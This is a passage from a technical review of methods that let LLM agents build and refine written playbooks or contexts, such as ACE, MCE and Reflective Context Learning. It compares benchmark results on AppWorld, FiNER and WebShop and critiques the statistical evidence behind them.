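s* = argmax over s of J_val( c*(s) ), where c*(s) = argmax over c of J_train( c; s )

Here s is a skill, and c is a context that an agent builds by following the skill. J_train and J_val are the scores on training and validation tasks. The inner part searches for the best context that a given skill can produce, and the outer part searches for the skill whose context does best on validation tasks. In practice, Meta Context Engineering (MCE) approximates this search with five iterations of four steps.

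1. A first agent reads the task description and the history of earlier skills, the contexts they produced and their scores. It writes a new skill, which can combine parts of several old ones.
2. The software runs the best context so far on the training tasks and records the results.
3. A second agent follows the new skill. It studies the results and writes a new context as a set of files, which can include code for choosing what to show the model for each question.
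4. The software scores the new context on validation tasks and keeps whichever is better, the new one or the previous best.

Unlike ACE's Curator, the second agent sees many attempts together and can reorganise everything. Reorganising brings back the risk of losing good material in a rewrite. As in GEPA, checking the validation score and keeping the old version protect against that loss.

Ye and colleagues compared the two systems on five kinds of task that each call for a single answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the questions in the first four, and the smaller Qwen3-8B answered those in the last. Scores are percentages correct for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses correct labels or gives wrong ones.

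| Task | No learned context | ACE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER: labels for figures in company filings | 58.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| USPTO-50k: ingredients for a chemical product | 6.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Symptom2Disease: diagnosis from symptoms | 63.7 | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| LawBench: criminal charges | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| AEGIS2: unsafe requests | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

MCE led on all five tasks. On average, it improved on the unaided model by 89.1%, compared with 70.7% for ACE, but these averages depend heavily on the chemistry task, where the unaided model scored only 6%. MCE solved two more of the 100 chemistry problems than ACE, and those two account for over a third of its lead in the average. On FiNER, which also had 100 questions, MCE got four more right. The diagnosis result is stronger, with 21 more correct out of 212.

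The evidence that the evolving skill itself produces the system's advantage is weak. On FiNER, the full system scored 75, the same agent without any skill scored 73, and the agent with one fixed skill scored 71, level with ACE. In online adaptation, where a single pass leaves no time for skills to evolve, the version without a skill beat the version with a fixed one on three of the five tasks. Much of the advantage may come from giving a capable agent a whole batch of results and letting it decide what to do with them.

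That agent ran on a different model, MiniMax M2.1, which could have caused the improvement. To check, Ye and colleagues ran ACE's Reflector and Curator on MiniMax M2.1 too. ACE's final score on FiNER fell from 70 to 67, and its playbook grew from 79,000 tokens to 114,000. It is therefore unlikely that MCE improved simply by drawing on MiniMax's knowledge. But the test can't show how much of the improvement came from MCE's method and how much from MiniMax's skill at working with files and code, because ACE doesn't use that skill. The researchers acknowledge that MCE depends on it.

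The comparison also shows how much ACE's playbook grows as it adds entries. On FiNER, the playbook had 12,000 tokens after one epoch, 23,000 after two and 79,000 at the end, while accuracy went from 71 to 69 to 70. MCE scored 73 with a context of 1,500 tokens and 75 with one of 20,000. But MCE's contexts can also be long, and the one for the chemistry task had 86,000 tokens. Five epochs on FiNER took 1.9 hours with MCE and 25.8 with ACE, because MCE handled attempts in batches.

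None of the five tasks involves a long series of actions, as AppWorld does. Ye and colleagues expect MCE to have more trouble with such tasks, because its agent would have to find the decisive mistake in each of many long trajectories. They also see less advantage from MCE on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. MCE has not been tested on agents that operate software, so the evidence for ACE is more relevant to them.

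### Sudden erasure and lasting errors

Separate entries protect a playbook from context collapse. If ACE's Curator returns a useless answer, the worst result under the default settings is a useless new entry. The protection is weaker with duplicate merging switched on because, according to the *ACE* review, a model then writes the combined text. The model could drop the condition that made one of the original entries correct. The damage would be limited to the merged entries but harder to notice than a collapse.

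A wrong entry is as safe from erasure as a correct one. The calendar agent's advice to offer the earliest slot in the manager's calendar could be tagged harmful a hundred times and still appear in every prompt. Further lessons can outweigh a few errors, but when an ACE experiment corrupted the Reflector at every step, the resulting playbook led to worse performance than having no playbook. Removing bad entries would require a person or an additional rule. A rule based on the counters would work only if the tags were accurate, and it would have kept the faulty AppWorld entry about always giving an answer, because the Reflector never tagged that entry as harmful.

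## Turning outcomes into lessons

The released version of ACE never removes an entry, so the quality of its playbook depends on the lessons the Reflector writes. The Reflector often has only the record of a long attempt and a single result at the end.

### From one result to one entry

Suppose the calendar agent takes 20 steps to arrange a meeting for six people. Its playbook has 200 entries, and the manager marks the attempt as a failure. The Reflector has to work out which decision caused the failure and which entry, if any, led the agent to make it. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. There are 4,000 ways to pair one step with one entry. Each result is only a pass or a fail, so even if every result ruled out half the remaining pairs, finding the right one would take 12 results.

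In practice the Reflector writes a lesson after one result, using other clues in the trajectory and the model's knowledge of meetings. If the agent booked a room for four, for example, the room's size is a likely cause of the failure. But the lesson then depends partly on the model's assumptions about what tends to go wrong, so the Reflector may attribute the failure to the room's size even if the real cause was a public holiday in one invitee's country.

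ACE relies on this kind of judgement when the Reflector tags entries as helpful or harmful. An alternative is to score each stored lesson by what happens after the agent uses it. Wang (2026), in *REFLEX*, does this in a system that evolves programs for control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. A language model rewrites a parent program with the help of stored code snippets, and the system runs the new program, the child. It then computes

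Δ = f(child) − f(parent)

where f is the program's score. If Δ is positive, each snippet the model reports using gains Δ, up to a maximum of 1. If it isn't, each loses half the size of the drop, up to a maximum of 0.5. Snippets start at 1, and the system retires one that falls below −1 after at least three retrievals.

This replaces an opinion with a measurement, but it measures the whole program. If the model used three snippets, all three get the same credit, even if the improvement came from a line the model wrote itself. The rule is lenient. A snippet followed equally often by a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5 has no effect on average, but its score rises by an average of 0.125 per use. The method also needs a score for the same task before and after each change, which an agent working for live users rarely has.

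### What different kinds of feedback reveal

Better feedback narrows down the possible causes before the Reflector has to guess.

| Feedback signal | What the Reflector can infer | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether the answer was wrong and how it differed | The reasoning that would have led to the right one |
| Complete correct solution | Where the agent's method departed from one that works | Other methods that would also have worked |
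| Results of individual tests | Which requirements the agent failed to meet | The decision that caused the failure |
| Error messages | Which command failed, and often why | Mistakes in code that runs normally |
| Pass or fail, or a numerical reward | Whether the attempt worked, or how well | Where it went wrong |
| The model's own assessment | Slips and contradictions it can recognise | Errors that follow from its own false beliefs |

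Two examples in the Reflector prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote for AppWorld show the difference. In the first, the agent has to add up payments involving the user's roommates. It searches payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and gets 79 instead of 1,068. The test report shows that the total is wrong. When labels are available, the Reflector also receives the reference program, which shows that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. In the second, the agent stops reading a list of playlists too early and finds 10 of 23. Its code runs without an error, so an agent that learned only from error messages would miss the problem.

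However, detailed tests don't guarantee a good playbook. Unit-test results fixed the faulty AppWorld rule about always giving an answer, but two of the three playbooks that Pham and colleagues built this way with Qwen3.8-27B still made the agent perform worse than it did without a playbook.

Wang's experiments test more cleanly how much a richer signal helps. In the full system, a model called the Critic looks at an image of how the program behaved, such as the path of a spacecraft, and writes a diagnosis. In a reduced version, the model that rewrites the program gets only numerical scores, and the system uses the saved model calls for more rewrites. Wang ran each version ten times on each of three control tasks, with a limit of 100 calls per run. The full system reached the target after a median of 13, 20 and 24 calls on the three tasks, compared with 28, 46 and 43 without diagnoses. When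 runs on one of the tasks were limited to 20 calls, both versions succeeded in six out of ten, so the diagnoses took some time to help. The tasks are also very different from office work, since every program gets an exact score.

### Finance tasks with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues compared playbooks built with and without correct answers on two financial benchmarks. In the online protocol, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role, the percentages of correct answers were:

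| Method | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no playbook | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE with correct answers | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE without | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet with correct answers | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet without | 68.3 | 62.5 |

On FiNER, both methods helped when the model could see the correct label after each answer, but both did worse than the base model when it could not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the stored text when feedback is unreliable. Without the correct labels, nothing in the task reveals that the model has picked the wrong label for a figure. If it confuses two labels while answering, it will probably confuse them again while reflecting, and the mistake then enters the playbook as advice.

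On Formula, by contrast, ACE gained 11 points over the base model without correct answers and scored two points higher than it did with them. The Formula scores are all whole or half percentages, which suggests that the test has 200 questions. The two-point difference would then be four questions, too few to show that correct answers hurt performance.

One possible reason is that a calculation gives the model more to check. If the model has written out the formula and the numbers, rereading them can reveal an arithmetic error. But Dynamic Cheatsheet lost five points on the same questions without access to correct answers, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

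Some of ACE's gain may also come from its prompt. The base model received the dataset's default prompt, while ACE's Generator prompt for FiNER asks for step-by-step reasoning and a second check of calculations. If ACE used similar instructions for Formula, they could have raised the score without any lessons. The ACE paper does not test the Generator prompt with an empty playbook on these tasks. The Dynamic Cheatsheet experiments included this kind of control to separate the effect of the prompt from that of memory.

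ACE's drop below the base model on FiNER did not recur when Zhang and colleagues tested three other models. Without correct answers, online ACE raised GPT-OSS-120B from 66.6 to 70.5, GPT-5.1 from 73.5 to 75.2 and Llama-3.3-70B from 62.5 to 63.6. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below the base model with all three, by as much as 10.8 points. The FiNER results suggest that without correct answers, ACE gains less and may score below the base model, while Dynamic Cheatsheet regularly does. On AppWorld, where an agent still sees the results of its code, ACE kept most of its gain without labels.

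Correct answers also mattered more than the strength of the Reflector. In offline adaptation on FiNER, ACE scored 78.3 with correct answers and 71.1 without them. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing DeepSeek-V3.1 as the Reflector while keeping the correct answers. ACE scored 76.6 with GPT-OSS-120B, which does worse than DeepSeek-V3.1 on the task itself, and 78.5 with GPT-5.1. The weaker Reflector may have done nearly as well because explaining a known answer is probably much easier than finding it.

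### Deliberate damage and honest mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested how harmful lessons in a playbook affect accuracy by instructing a Reflector to write them at fixed intervals during offline training on FiNER. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons, 77.0% with them at every tenth step, and 76.1% at every fifth. With harmful lessons at every step, it fell to 66.7%, four points below the model with no playbook.

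These results are reassuring about occasional errors. When one step in five is corrupted, the Reflector still has the correct answers when it writes the other lessons. Harmful entries are then in the minority and probably contradict the good ones, which could lead the Generator to ignore them.

A plausible mistake has a different effect when the Reflector makes it consistently. For example, if the Reflector misunderstands how two FiNER labels differ, it will do so whenever the pair comes up, so the playbook will contain several entries that agree with each other and none that disagree. The Reflector's tags will also support those entries. The AppWorld rule about always giving an answer was a mistake of this kind. A closer test of this would give the Reflector the same wrong label for one category every time, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

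As a rough comparison, the score in offline adaptation fell by 7.2 points in their experiment without correct answers. That is over three times the 2.2 points lost to sabotage at every fifth step, even though the Reflector was meant to help in the experiment without answers.

### Six additions to the loop

In *Reflective Context Learning* (April 2026), Vassilyev and colleagues borrow techniques from training model weights to get better lessons from the same kinds of feedback. They make six additions to a simplified version of ACE that reflects on one failed attempt at a time. This version doesn't merge duplicates or repeat rounds of reflection, but unlike the released ACE software, it can also rewrite and delete entries.

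| Addition | Fault it addresses | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | One unusual failure dominates an update | Running tasks |
| Grouped rollouts | A hard task looks like a bad decision | Running tasks |
| Dual-trace credit assignment | The result doesn't show which entries mattered | Reflection |
| Structured diagnosis | The Reflector merely retells the attempt | Reflection |
| Failure replay | The agent loses a skill, or one edit doesn't fix a failure | Choosing tasks |
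| Optimizer state | A later edit reverses an earlier one | Editing |

**Batching** collects up to three failures from different tasks before each update. The Reflector diagnoses each one separately, and the editing step sees all the diagnoses:

C(t+1) = f( C(t), Δ₁, …, Δₖ )

Here each Δ is a written diagnosis, and k is the number of failures. The editing model looks for problems that recur and ignores those that appear only once.

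**Grouped rollouts** run each task three times with the same playbook. If some attempts pass and others fail, the Reflector gets one of each:

Δ = g( τ⁺, τ⁻, r⁺, r⁻, C(t) )

The plus sign marks the successful attempt and the minus sign the failed one. Since the task and the playbook are the same, neither can explain the difference in outcome. In the calendar example, the Reflector might identify that the agent consulted Omar's calendar in the successful attempt but skipped it in the failed one. This comparison is the only addition that gives the Reflector successful attempts to analyze. If all three attempts have the same result, the Reflector goes back to analyzing a single failure.

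**Dual-trace credit assignment** runs each task a second time with playbook annotations that prompt the agent to cite the entries it consults, report when it is unsure and point out missing guidance. The Reflector reads both attempts but sees only the result of the ordinary one, because the annotations change how the agent behaves. For the same reason, the entries cited in the annotated attempt may not be the ones that influenced the ordinary attempt. The agent could also be wrong about which entries influenced it.

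In **structured diagnosis**, which Vassilyev and colleagues call auxiliary losses, the Reflector classifies each failure as a gap the playbook could fill, chance variation in the agent's behaviour, or a task the agent can't solve. It also identifies the root cause and what the playbook lacks. When the Reflector attributes a failure to chance, the editing step is more likely to leave the playbook unchanged.

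**Failure replay** puts failed tasks into a pool, which supplies half of the tasks for later updates. A task leaves the pool after a set number of consecutive passes. It also leaves after too many consecutive failures, so that impossible tasks don't take up too much of the training.

**Optimizer state** is a running document about the playbook's development. It records what changed and why, which entries seem to work, and which suspected problems remain unconfirmed. A separate model call updates it after each round:

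S(t+1) = h( S(t), Δ₁, …, Δₖ, C(t), C(t+1) )

The editing step reads S(t), but the Reflector doesn't, so earlier conclusions don't directly influence its diagnosis of a new failure. They can still influence it through the playbook, which the Reflector reads.

### Results on three benchmarks

Vassilyev and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for both reflection and editing and trained each playbook for 30 iterations. Two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, carried out the tasks. Besides AppWorld, the benchmarks were BrowseComp+ and RewardBench2. BrowseComp+ has 150 test questions that require web research, and RewardBench2 has 281 test examples in which the model ranks candidate answers.

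| Version | AppWorld normal, Lite | AppWorld normal, Nano | BrowseComp+, Lite | BrowseComp+, Nano | RewardBench2, Lite | RewardBench2, Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting playbook | 78.0 | 81.5 | 28.9 | 40.7 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| GEPA | 82.7 | 76.2 | 35.3 | 48.7 | 79.2 | 76.5 |
| ACE | 83.3 | 86.9 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 62.7 |
| ACE + batching | 88.7 | 87.2 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 82.9 | 63.6 |
| ACE + grouped rollouts | 86.3 | 86.8 | 38.7 | 50.7 | 81.5 | 77.8 |
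| ACE + dual-trace credit | 83.9 | 84.5 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 77.2 | 63.5 |
| ACE + structured diagnosis | 86.3 | 89.2 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 82.5 | 71.2 |
| ACE + failure replay | 84.5 | 82.7 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 80.4 | 65.4 |
| ACE + optimizer state | 88.1 | 84.5 | 36.0 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 69.9 |
| All six | 89.3 | 89.1 | 37.3 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 69.8 |

The top row is a no-memory baseline for BrowseComp+, where the playbook started empty, but not for AppWorld or RewardBench2. The researchers gave the agents a separate short, hand-written playbook for each of those two.

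ACE improved on the starting playbook in every column except the last, where Nano fell from 67.2 to 62.7 on RewardBench2, or about 13 more wrong rankings. Vassilyev and colleagues think that step-by-step rules learned from failures interfered with what should be a single judgement. Grouped rollouts raised the score to 77.8, which the researchers attribute to the contrast between correct and incorrect rankings made with the same playbook. This explanation is plausible, but GEPA reached 76.5 without grouped rollouts, so GEPA's validation check may protect against the same problem.

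Combining the components helped less than their separate results might suggest. Across these six columns and two more for AppWorld's harder test, the full system beat ACE by an average of 3.2 points. Structured diagnosis alone beat ACE by 3.5 points and needs no extra attempts, while the full system runs each task four times. On this evidence, getting a better diagnosis from each failure is at least as useful as collecting more attempts.

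Vassilyev and colleagues don't report building any of these playbooks more than once, and they give no error bars. A few scores, such as 56.4% on 150 questions, can't come from a single pass over the test set, so they may have averaged several evaluations of some playbooks. Averaging would reduce the noise in testing but not the variation from one playbook to the next. Pham and colleagues found that an ACE playbook built from the same tasks in a different order can go from helpful to harmful, so a difference of a few points between two rows is weak evidence that either setup is better.

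A strong model such as Opus that writes lessons for weaker ones can pass on its own knowledge as well as what it learns from the attempts. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their main ACE experiments by using the same model in every role. When Vassilyev and colleagues tried all nine combinations of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as Reflector and editor, the best score on AppWorld's harder test came from an Opus Reflector with a Sonnet editor. They suggest that a very capable editor may read too much into a diagnosis instead of applying it, but this too rests on small differences between single runs.

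The starting playbook affected the results much more. Starting from an empty playbook on AppWorld's harder test, ACE scored 44.2 and the full system scored 72.4. The full system's lead shrank to 3.8 points when the playbook started with seven good entries, and to 0.9 with nine. If the empty-playbook result holds up, the additions matter most when the agent has to discover everything for itself.

### Lost skills and lucky attempts

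Vassilyev and colleagues tested the Lite agent on the same 57 AppWorld tasks after every iteration. In every version, the agent solved each task at some point, but no single playbook let it solve all 57. They measured instability as the share of tasks the agent had solved within the last five checkpoints but failed at the current one. Instability averaged 12.3 percentage points with structured diagnosis, the lowest of any version, and 12.8 with all six additions.

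They treat this gap as forgetting, and some of it may be. But a gap would also appear if the playbook never changed. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would solve almost all of them at least once in five attempts, yet fail about 20% of them on any given attempt. Grouped rollouts work only because the agent's results vary between attempts with the same playbook. Repeated tests of a frozen playbook would show how much of the instability comes from chance, but the paper doesn't report any.

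The same caution applies to the rates at which the agent recovered lost tasks, which were 96% with batching, 92% with optimizer state and 76% with structured diagnosis. Vassilyev and colleagues interpret the last figure as a sign that structured diagnosis makes careful edits, which rarely cause losses, but the losses they do cause tend to be permanent.

### Why the additions don't add up

Adding a technique to ACE and removing it from the full system are different experiments. Let V be the score with a given set of techniques, so that V(none) is the score of plain ACE. Adding technique j to plain ACE measures V(only j) − V(none), while removing it from the full system measures V(all) − V(all except j). The two results agree only if each technique contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

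Suppose two techniques both prevent the agent from forgetting. Either one raises the score from 80 to 86, and together they raise it to 87. Each looks valuable when added alone, but removing one from the pair costs only a point. If instead neither helps without the other, adding one does nothing and removing one loses the whole gain. Vassilyev and colleagues found large mismatches of this kind for GPT-5.4 Nano. The table gives the change in points:

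| Technique | BrowseComp+, added to ACE | BrowseComp+, removed from full system | RewardBench2, added to ACE | RewardBench2, removed from full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | −1.7 | −14.6 | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| Grouped rollouts | +0.7 | −6.0 | +15.1 | −11.3 |
| Dual-trace credit | −3.7 | −10.0 | +0.8 | +5.3 |
| Structured diagnosis | +4.7 | −2.0 | +8.5 | +12.6 |
| Failure replay | −2.7 | −18.0 | +2.7 | −10.4 |
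| Optimizer state | +6.4 | −4.6 | +7.2 | −5.7 |

Adding failure replay to ACE slightly lowered the BrowseComp+ score, but removing it from the full system cut the score by 18 points to 33.3, below the score with the empty starting playbook. The other five techniques may make so many changes that the agent needs to revisit old failures. Or that training run may have gone badly, since each result requires a newly built playbook and chance affects every one. Grouped rollouts have the most consistent record. Removing them lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons across both agents and left it unchanged in the other.

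The same difficulty affects credit for single entries. Pham and colleagues point out that the value of a group of lessons can depend on which other groups are in the prompt, so they define its effect as an average over random selections of the other groups. If one group adds ten points only when a second is present, and the second is present half the time, the first group's average effect is five points. A helpful or harmful tag cannot record that dependence.

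### Where the comparison with gradients fails

Vassilyev and colleagues say only that a diagnosis serves the same function as a gradient. The stronger claim that written feedback also works like a gradient can be tested. Training weights on wrong answers pushes a model towards those answers, so if the stronger claim is true, wrong answers should also ruin a prompt.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether prompt optimisation depends on correct training answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, and optimised a prompt on 30 training questions per task. In some versions they replaced every correct answer with a wrong one, and in others they left the answers out. They repeated the whole process 30 times for each setting without a validation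 check. Wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy on any task, while leaving the answers out lowered it only on the logic puzzles. Each comparison had about a 79% chance of detecting a large drop, so the experiment could have missed smaller ones.

Melcer and colleagues think the optimised prompts mostly contained general advice, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding "unknown" as a conclusion or keeping answers within the length limit. A model can arrive at such advice, and benefit from it, whether or not the answers are right, so a higher score after reflection doesn't prove that the lessons came from the feedback. The need for more specific lessons would explain why correct answers mattered so much for ACE on FiNER with DeepSeek-V3.1, since a lesson about which of 139 labels applies is useless if the label is wrong.

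The analogy is also weak on how large a change to make and how to combine evidence. A gradient update has a step size, a number that scales each change, but an edit in words has no such setting. Averaging gradients from several examples reduces random error by a known amount because opposite errors cancel out. An editing model that reads three diagnoses doesn't average them, and if the Reflector made the same mistake in all three, reading them together won't remove it.

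Conflicting diagnoses can also lower scores. On BrowseComp+, batching lowered the Lite agent's score from 37.3 to 31.3, which Vassilyev and colleagues attribute to an editor overloaded with competing recommendations. When the Reflector read all three failures together and wrote one diagnosis, the score was 9.4 points higher than with separate diagnoses. On AppWorld's normal tasks, where the remaining failures had less in common, the same change lowered the score by 3.6 points.

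## Results with and without a playbook

Three studies compared agents with and without a playbook on overlapping benchmarks and got different results. The ACE paper reports gains on AppWorld for every model tested there. In the consolidation study, agents usually did worse with lessons than with the stored episodes the lessons came from. Pham and colleagues found that agents scored slightly lower on average with ACE playbooks than with no playbook, but higher with Dynamic Cheatsheet memories than with no playbook.

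The table gives the main results. In cells with two scores, the Reflector was given the correct answers for the first score but not the second.

| Study | Model | Task | No memory | Playbook | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE paper | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, offline | 42.4 | ACE: 59.4 / 57.2 | GEPA: 46.4 |
| ACE paper | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, online | 42.4 | ACE: 59.5 | Dynamic Cheatsheet: 51.9 |
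| ACE paper | GPT-OSS-120B | AppWorld, offline | 34.6 | ACE: 40.5 / 39.4 | GEPA: 37.7 |
| ACE paper | GPT-OSS-120B | AppWorld, online | 34.6 | ACE: 42.2 | Dynamic Cheatsheet: 33.1 |
| ACE paper | GPT-5.1 | AppWorld normal, offline | 54.2 | ACE: 60.2 / 61.3 | GEPA: 56.2 |
| ACE paper | GPT-5.1 | AppWorld normal, online | 54.2 | ACE: 65.8 | Dynamic Cheatsheet: 58.9 |
| Consolidation study | Qwen3.5-27B | AppWorld | 66 | ACE: 76 / 65 | All episodes: 73 |
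| Consolidation study | GPT-5-Mini | AppWorld | 14 | ACE: 10 / 13 | All episodes: 23 |
| Consolidation study | GPT-5.4-Mini | AppWorld | 52 | ACE: 57 / 52 | All episodes: 59 |
| Consolidation study | Claude Haiku 4.5 | AppWorld | 68 | ACE: 60 / 74 | All episodes: 66 |
| Consolidation study | GPT-5.4-Mini | ALFWorld | 54 | ACE: 85 / 79 | All episodes: 90 |
| Consolidation study | GPT-5-Mini | ALFWorld | 52 | ACE: 56 / 60 | All episodes: 81 |
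| Consolidation study | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld | 79 | ACE: 83 / 73 | All episodes: 92 |
| Pham and colleagues | Three open models | Eleven settings on three benchmarks | 54.4 | ACE: 51.2 | Curated playbook: 67.2 |
| Pham and colleagues | Three open models | Eight settings on three benchmarks | 53.8 | Dynamic Cheatsheet: 61.3 | Best of three playbooks: 66.9 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not always between rows. The ACE paper averages task completion and scenario completion. Its averages cover both the normal and the challenge tasks, except those for GPT-5.1. The consolidation study measures only task completion, on 100 tasks drawn equally from the two sets. Pham and colleagues average the success rates on AppWorld and ALFWorld with WebShop's purchase reward.

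### Gains in the original experiments

With DeepSeek-V3.1, offline ACE raised the AppWorld average by 17.0 points when given correct answers and by 14.8 without them. GEPA raised it by 4.0 points, and in-context learning, which fills the prompt with worked training examples, raised it by 3.6.

ACE's gain is larger when measured by scenario completion than by task completion. When ACE had correct answers, task completion rose by an average of 14.2 points over the two test sets, and scenario completion rose by 19.7. Scenario completion depends on consistency across the variants of a task.

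In the online comparison, ACE's score of 59.5 includes the gain from an offline warm-up. Without the warm-up, ACE's lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet falls from 7.6 points to 4.2. Dynamic Cheatsheet also completed more of the normal scenarios than ACE did with the warm-up, 58.9% against 53.6%, a difference of only three scenarios.

Some of the gains quoted in the ACE paper's text don't match its tables. The text gives ACE's offline lead as 12.3 points over in-context learning and 11.9 over GEPA, but the table gives 13.4 and 13.0. The headline gain of 10.6 points on agent tasks equals the average of 12.3, 11.9 and the online lead of 7.6. With the table's figures, the average is 11.3, so the text slightly understates ACE's advantage. Both averages measure ACE's lead over rival methods, not over an agent with no playbook.

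The other two models gained less. Offline ACE with correct answers added 5.9 points with GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-5.1, tested only on the normal tasks, it added 6.0 points, compared with 17.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same tasks. GPT-5.1 completed eight more of the 168 tasks with ACE, which on its own could be chance. But ACE beat the base agent in all nine AppWorld comparisons across the three models, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance.

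ACE also helped outside AppWorld. When given correct answers, offline ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average accuracy on FiNER and Formula from 69.1% to 81.9%, while GEPA reached 72.5%. On DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached 76.4%. ACE's advantage over GEPA was much smaller on BIRD-SQL, where the model translates questions into database queries. ACE raised the score from 47.8 to 52.9 and GEPA raised it to 52.2, with GEPA ahead on the moderate and challenging questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the queries, so part of the difference may come from the grader.

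On 20 September 2025, the top agent on AppWorld's public leaderboard was IBM's CUGA, which ran on GPT-4.1 and averaged 60.3. ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 was close behind at 59.4. Newer models can do as well on the normal tasks without a playbook. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B completed 78.4% of them this way, compared with 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with ACE. A playbook that helped a 2025 model may therefore be of little use to a 2026 model.

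### Lessons and the episodes behind them

An agent that beats one with no memory by using written lessons might have done even better with the records those lessons came from, so the comparison doesn't show that writing them was worthwhile. The calendar agent, for example, could have read the record of Priya's declined invitation instead of the entry about time zones. The consolidation study tested this by giving some agents the stored episodes and others the lessons that ACE had written from them.

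The AppWorld pool held 140 attempts, 90 by a GPT-4o agent and 50 by a Qwen3.5-27B agent. Averaged over the four models in the table, the agents scored 50.0 with no memory, about 51 with either version of ACE, and 55.3 with all the episodes.

ACE beat the full set of episodes in two cases. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76 with ACE when the Reflector had correct answers, against 73 with episodes, and Haiku scored 74 with ACE when the Reflector had no correct answers, against 66. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so Qwen's lead is weak evidence that ACE is better. Both models did worse with the other version of ACE than with no memory. Haiku scored 14 points lower when the Reflector had correct answers, which is hard to explain by the quality of the feedback. One playbook may have turned out much better than the other by chance.

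The episodes had a clearer advantage on ALFWorld, where they beat both versions of ACE with all three models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison four times with two of the models, the order stayed the same. GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 51.6 with no memory, 75.3 with ACE and 91.1 with all episodes. GPT-5-Mini averaged 50.5, 60.4 and 81.9, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues mark a lesson-based method as beaten if any of six episode-based versions outscored it. The six were the full set of episodes, three smaller samples, and two sets from which a model had removed episodes. One of six versions is likely to score well by chance. But ACE also loses to the full set alone in six of eight comparisons on AppWorld and all six on ALFWorld.

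In the AppWorld test, the agents read a separate prose summary of each attempt, which Qwen3.5-27B had written to save space, instead of the full trajectories. The test is therefore not a clear comparison between raw and condensed experience. The result suggests that combining attempts into general lessons lost useful information, but it doesn't show that all condensing is harmful.

The difference between summaries and full demonstrations may also explain why in-context learning helped so little in the ACE paper. Full demonstrations fill a prompt much faster, so fewer of them fit. The summaries also came with the outcome of each attempt, so the agent could learn from failures as well as successes.

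The stored text of episodes grows with every task, and the consolidation study acknowledges that an agent can't keep everything indefinitely. But with only 16 episodes, the same models averaged 52.0 on AppWorld and 72.3 on ALFWorld, close to ACE's 50.8 and 74.7 with correct answers. A playbook that does no better than 16 short summaries is hard to justify, even if it does better than no memory.

### Whole playbooks and no playbook

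Pham and colleagues tested more playbooks than either of the other studies did. They used Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, and built three playbooks for each combination of model, benchmark and feedback. They tested each playbook three times on the full set of held-out tasks. The 9B model solved almost no ALFWorld tasks, so they left out that model and benchmark pairing.

The overall ACE average, 51.2 with a playbook and 54.4 without, combines very different results:

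| Benchmark and feedback | No playbook | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Reflector sees pass or fail | 56.3 | 29.9 | not applicable |
| AppWorld, Reflector sees each test result | 56.0 | 50.0 | not applicable |
| AppWorld, no result shown | 56.3 | not applicable | 54.6 |
| WebShop | 45.3 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| ALFWorld | 62.8 | 87.0 | 80.5 |

ACE's overall deficit comes from the three AppWorld settings with pass-or-fail feedback. Without them, ACE averages 59.2 and the agent without a playbook averages 53.7. Across all eleven settings, the effect ranges from a loss of 59.2 points to a gain of 33.7. If we treat the settings as a random sample, the average loss of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 7.5. The study is therefore only weak evidence that ACE playbooks are harmful on average, though it strongly suggests that their effects vary widely.

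The length of the playbooks doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the researchers removed lessons at random until at most 40% of the text remained, the ACE average hardly changed, at 50.9. If too much text had been distracting the agents, removing it should have raised the average.

On WebShop, playbooks lowered the 9B model's average from 43.8 to 32.4. Pham and colleagues traced part of the loss to lessons that encourage caution by adding groups of lessons to the prompt at random. The agent bought something in 27.0% of episodes when the prompt included the group with instructions to verify products again or abandon them, compared with 38.5% without it. Episodes without a purchase earn no reward.

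The researchers had run the models with extended reasoning turned off, and this might have made them worse at writing or applying lessons. So they built another WebShop playbook for the 9B model with reasoning on. The model scored 26.4 with the playbook and 46.3 without it, almost the same drop as the first playbook had caused with reasoning off.

Dynamic Cheatsheet did better in Pham and colleagues' tests than in the ACE paper, where it trailed ACE on AppWorld with all three models. One likely reason is that Pham and colleagues had the model rewrite its memory after each batch of tasks instead of after every task. On AppWorld, a batch size of 16 means about six rewrites per pass through the 90 training tasks, so the model has fewer chances to lose stored text. They also used different models, so batch size may not account for the whole difference.

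### Variation between growth runs

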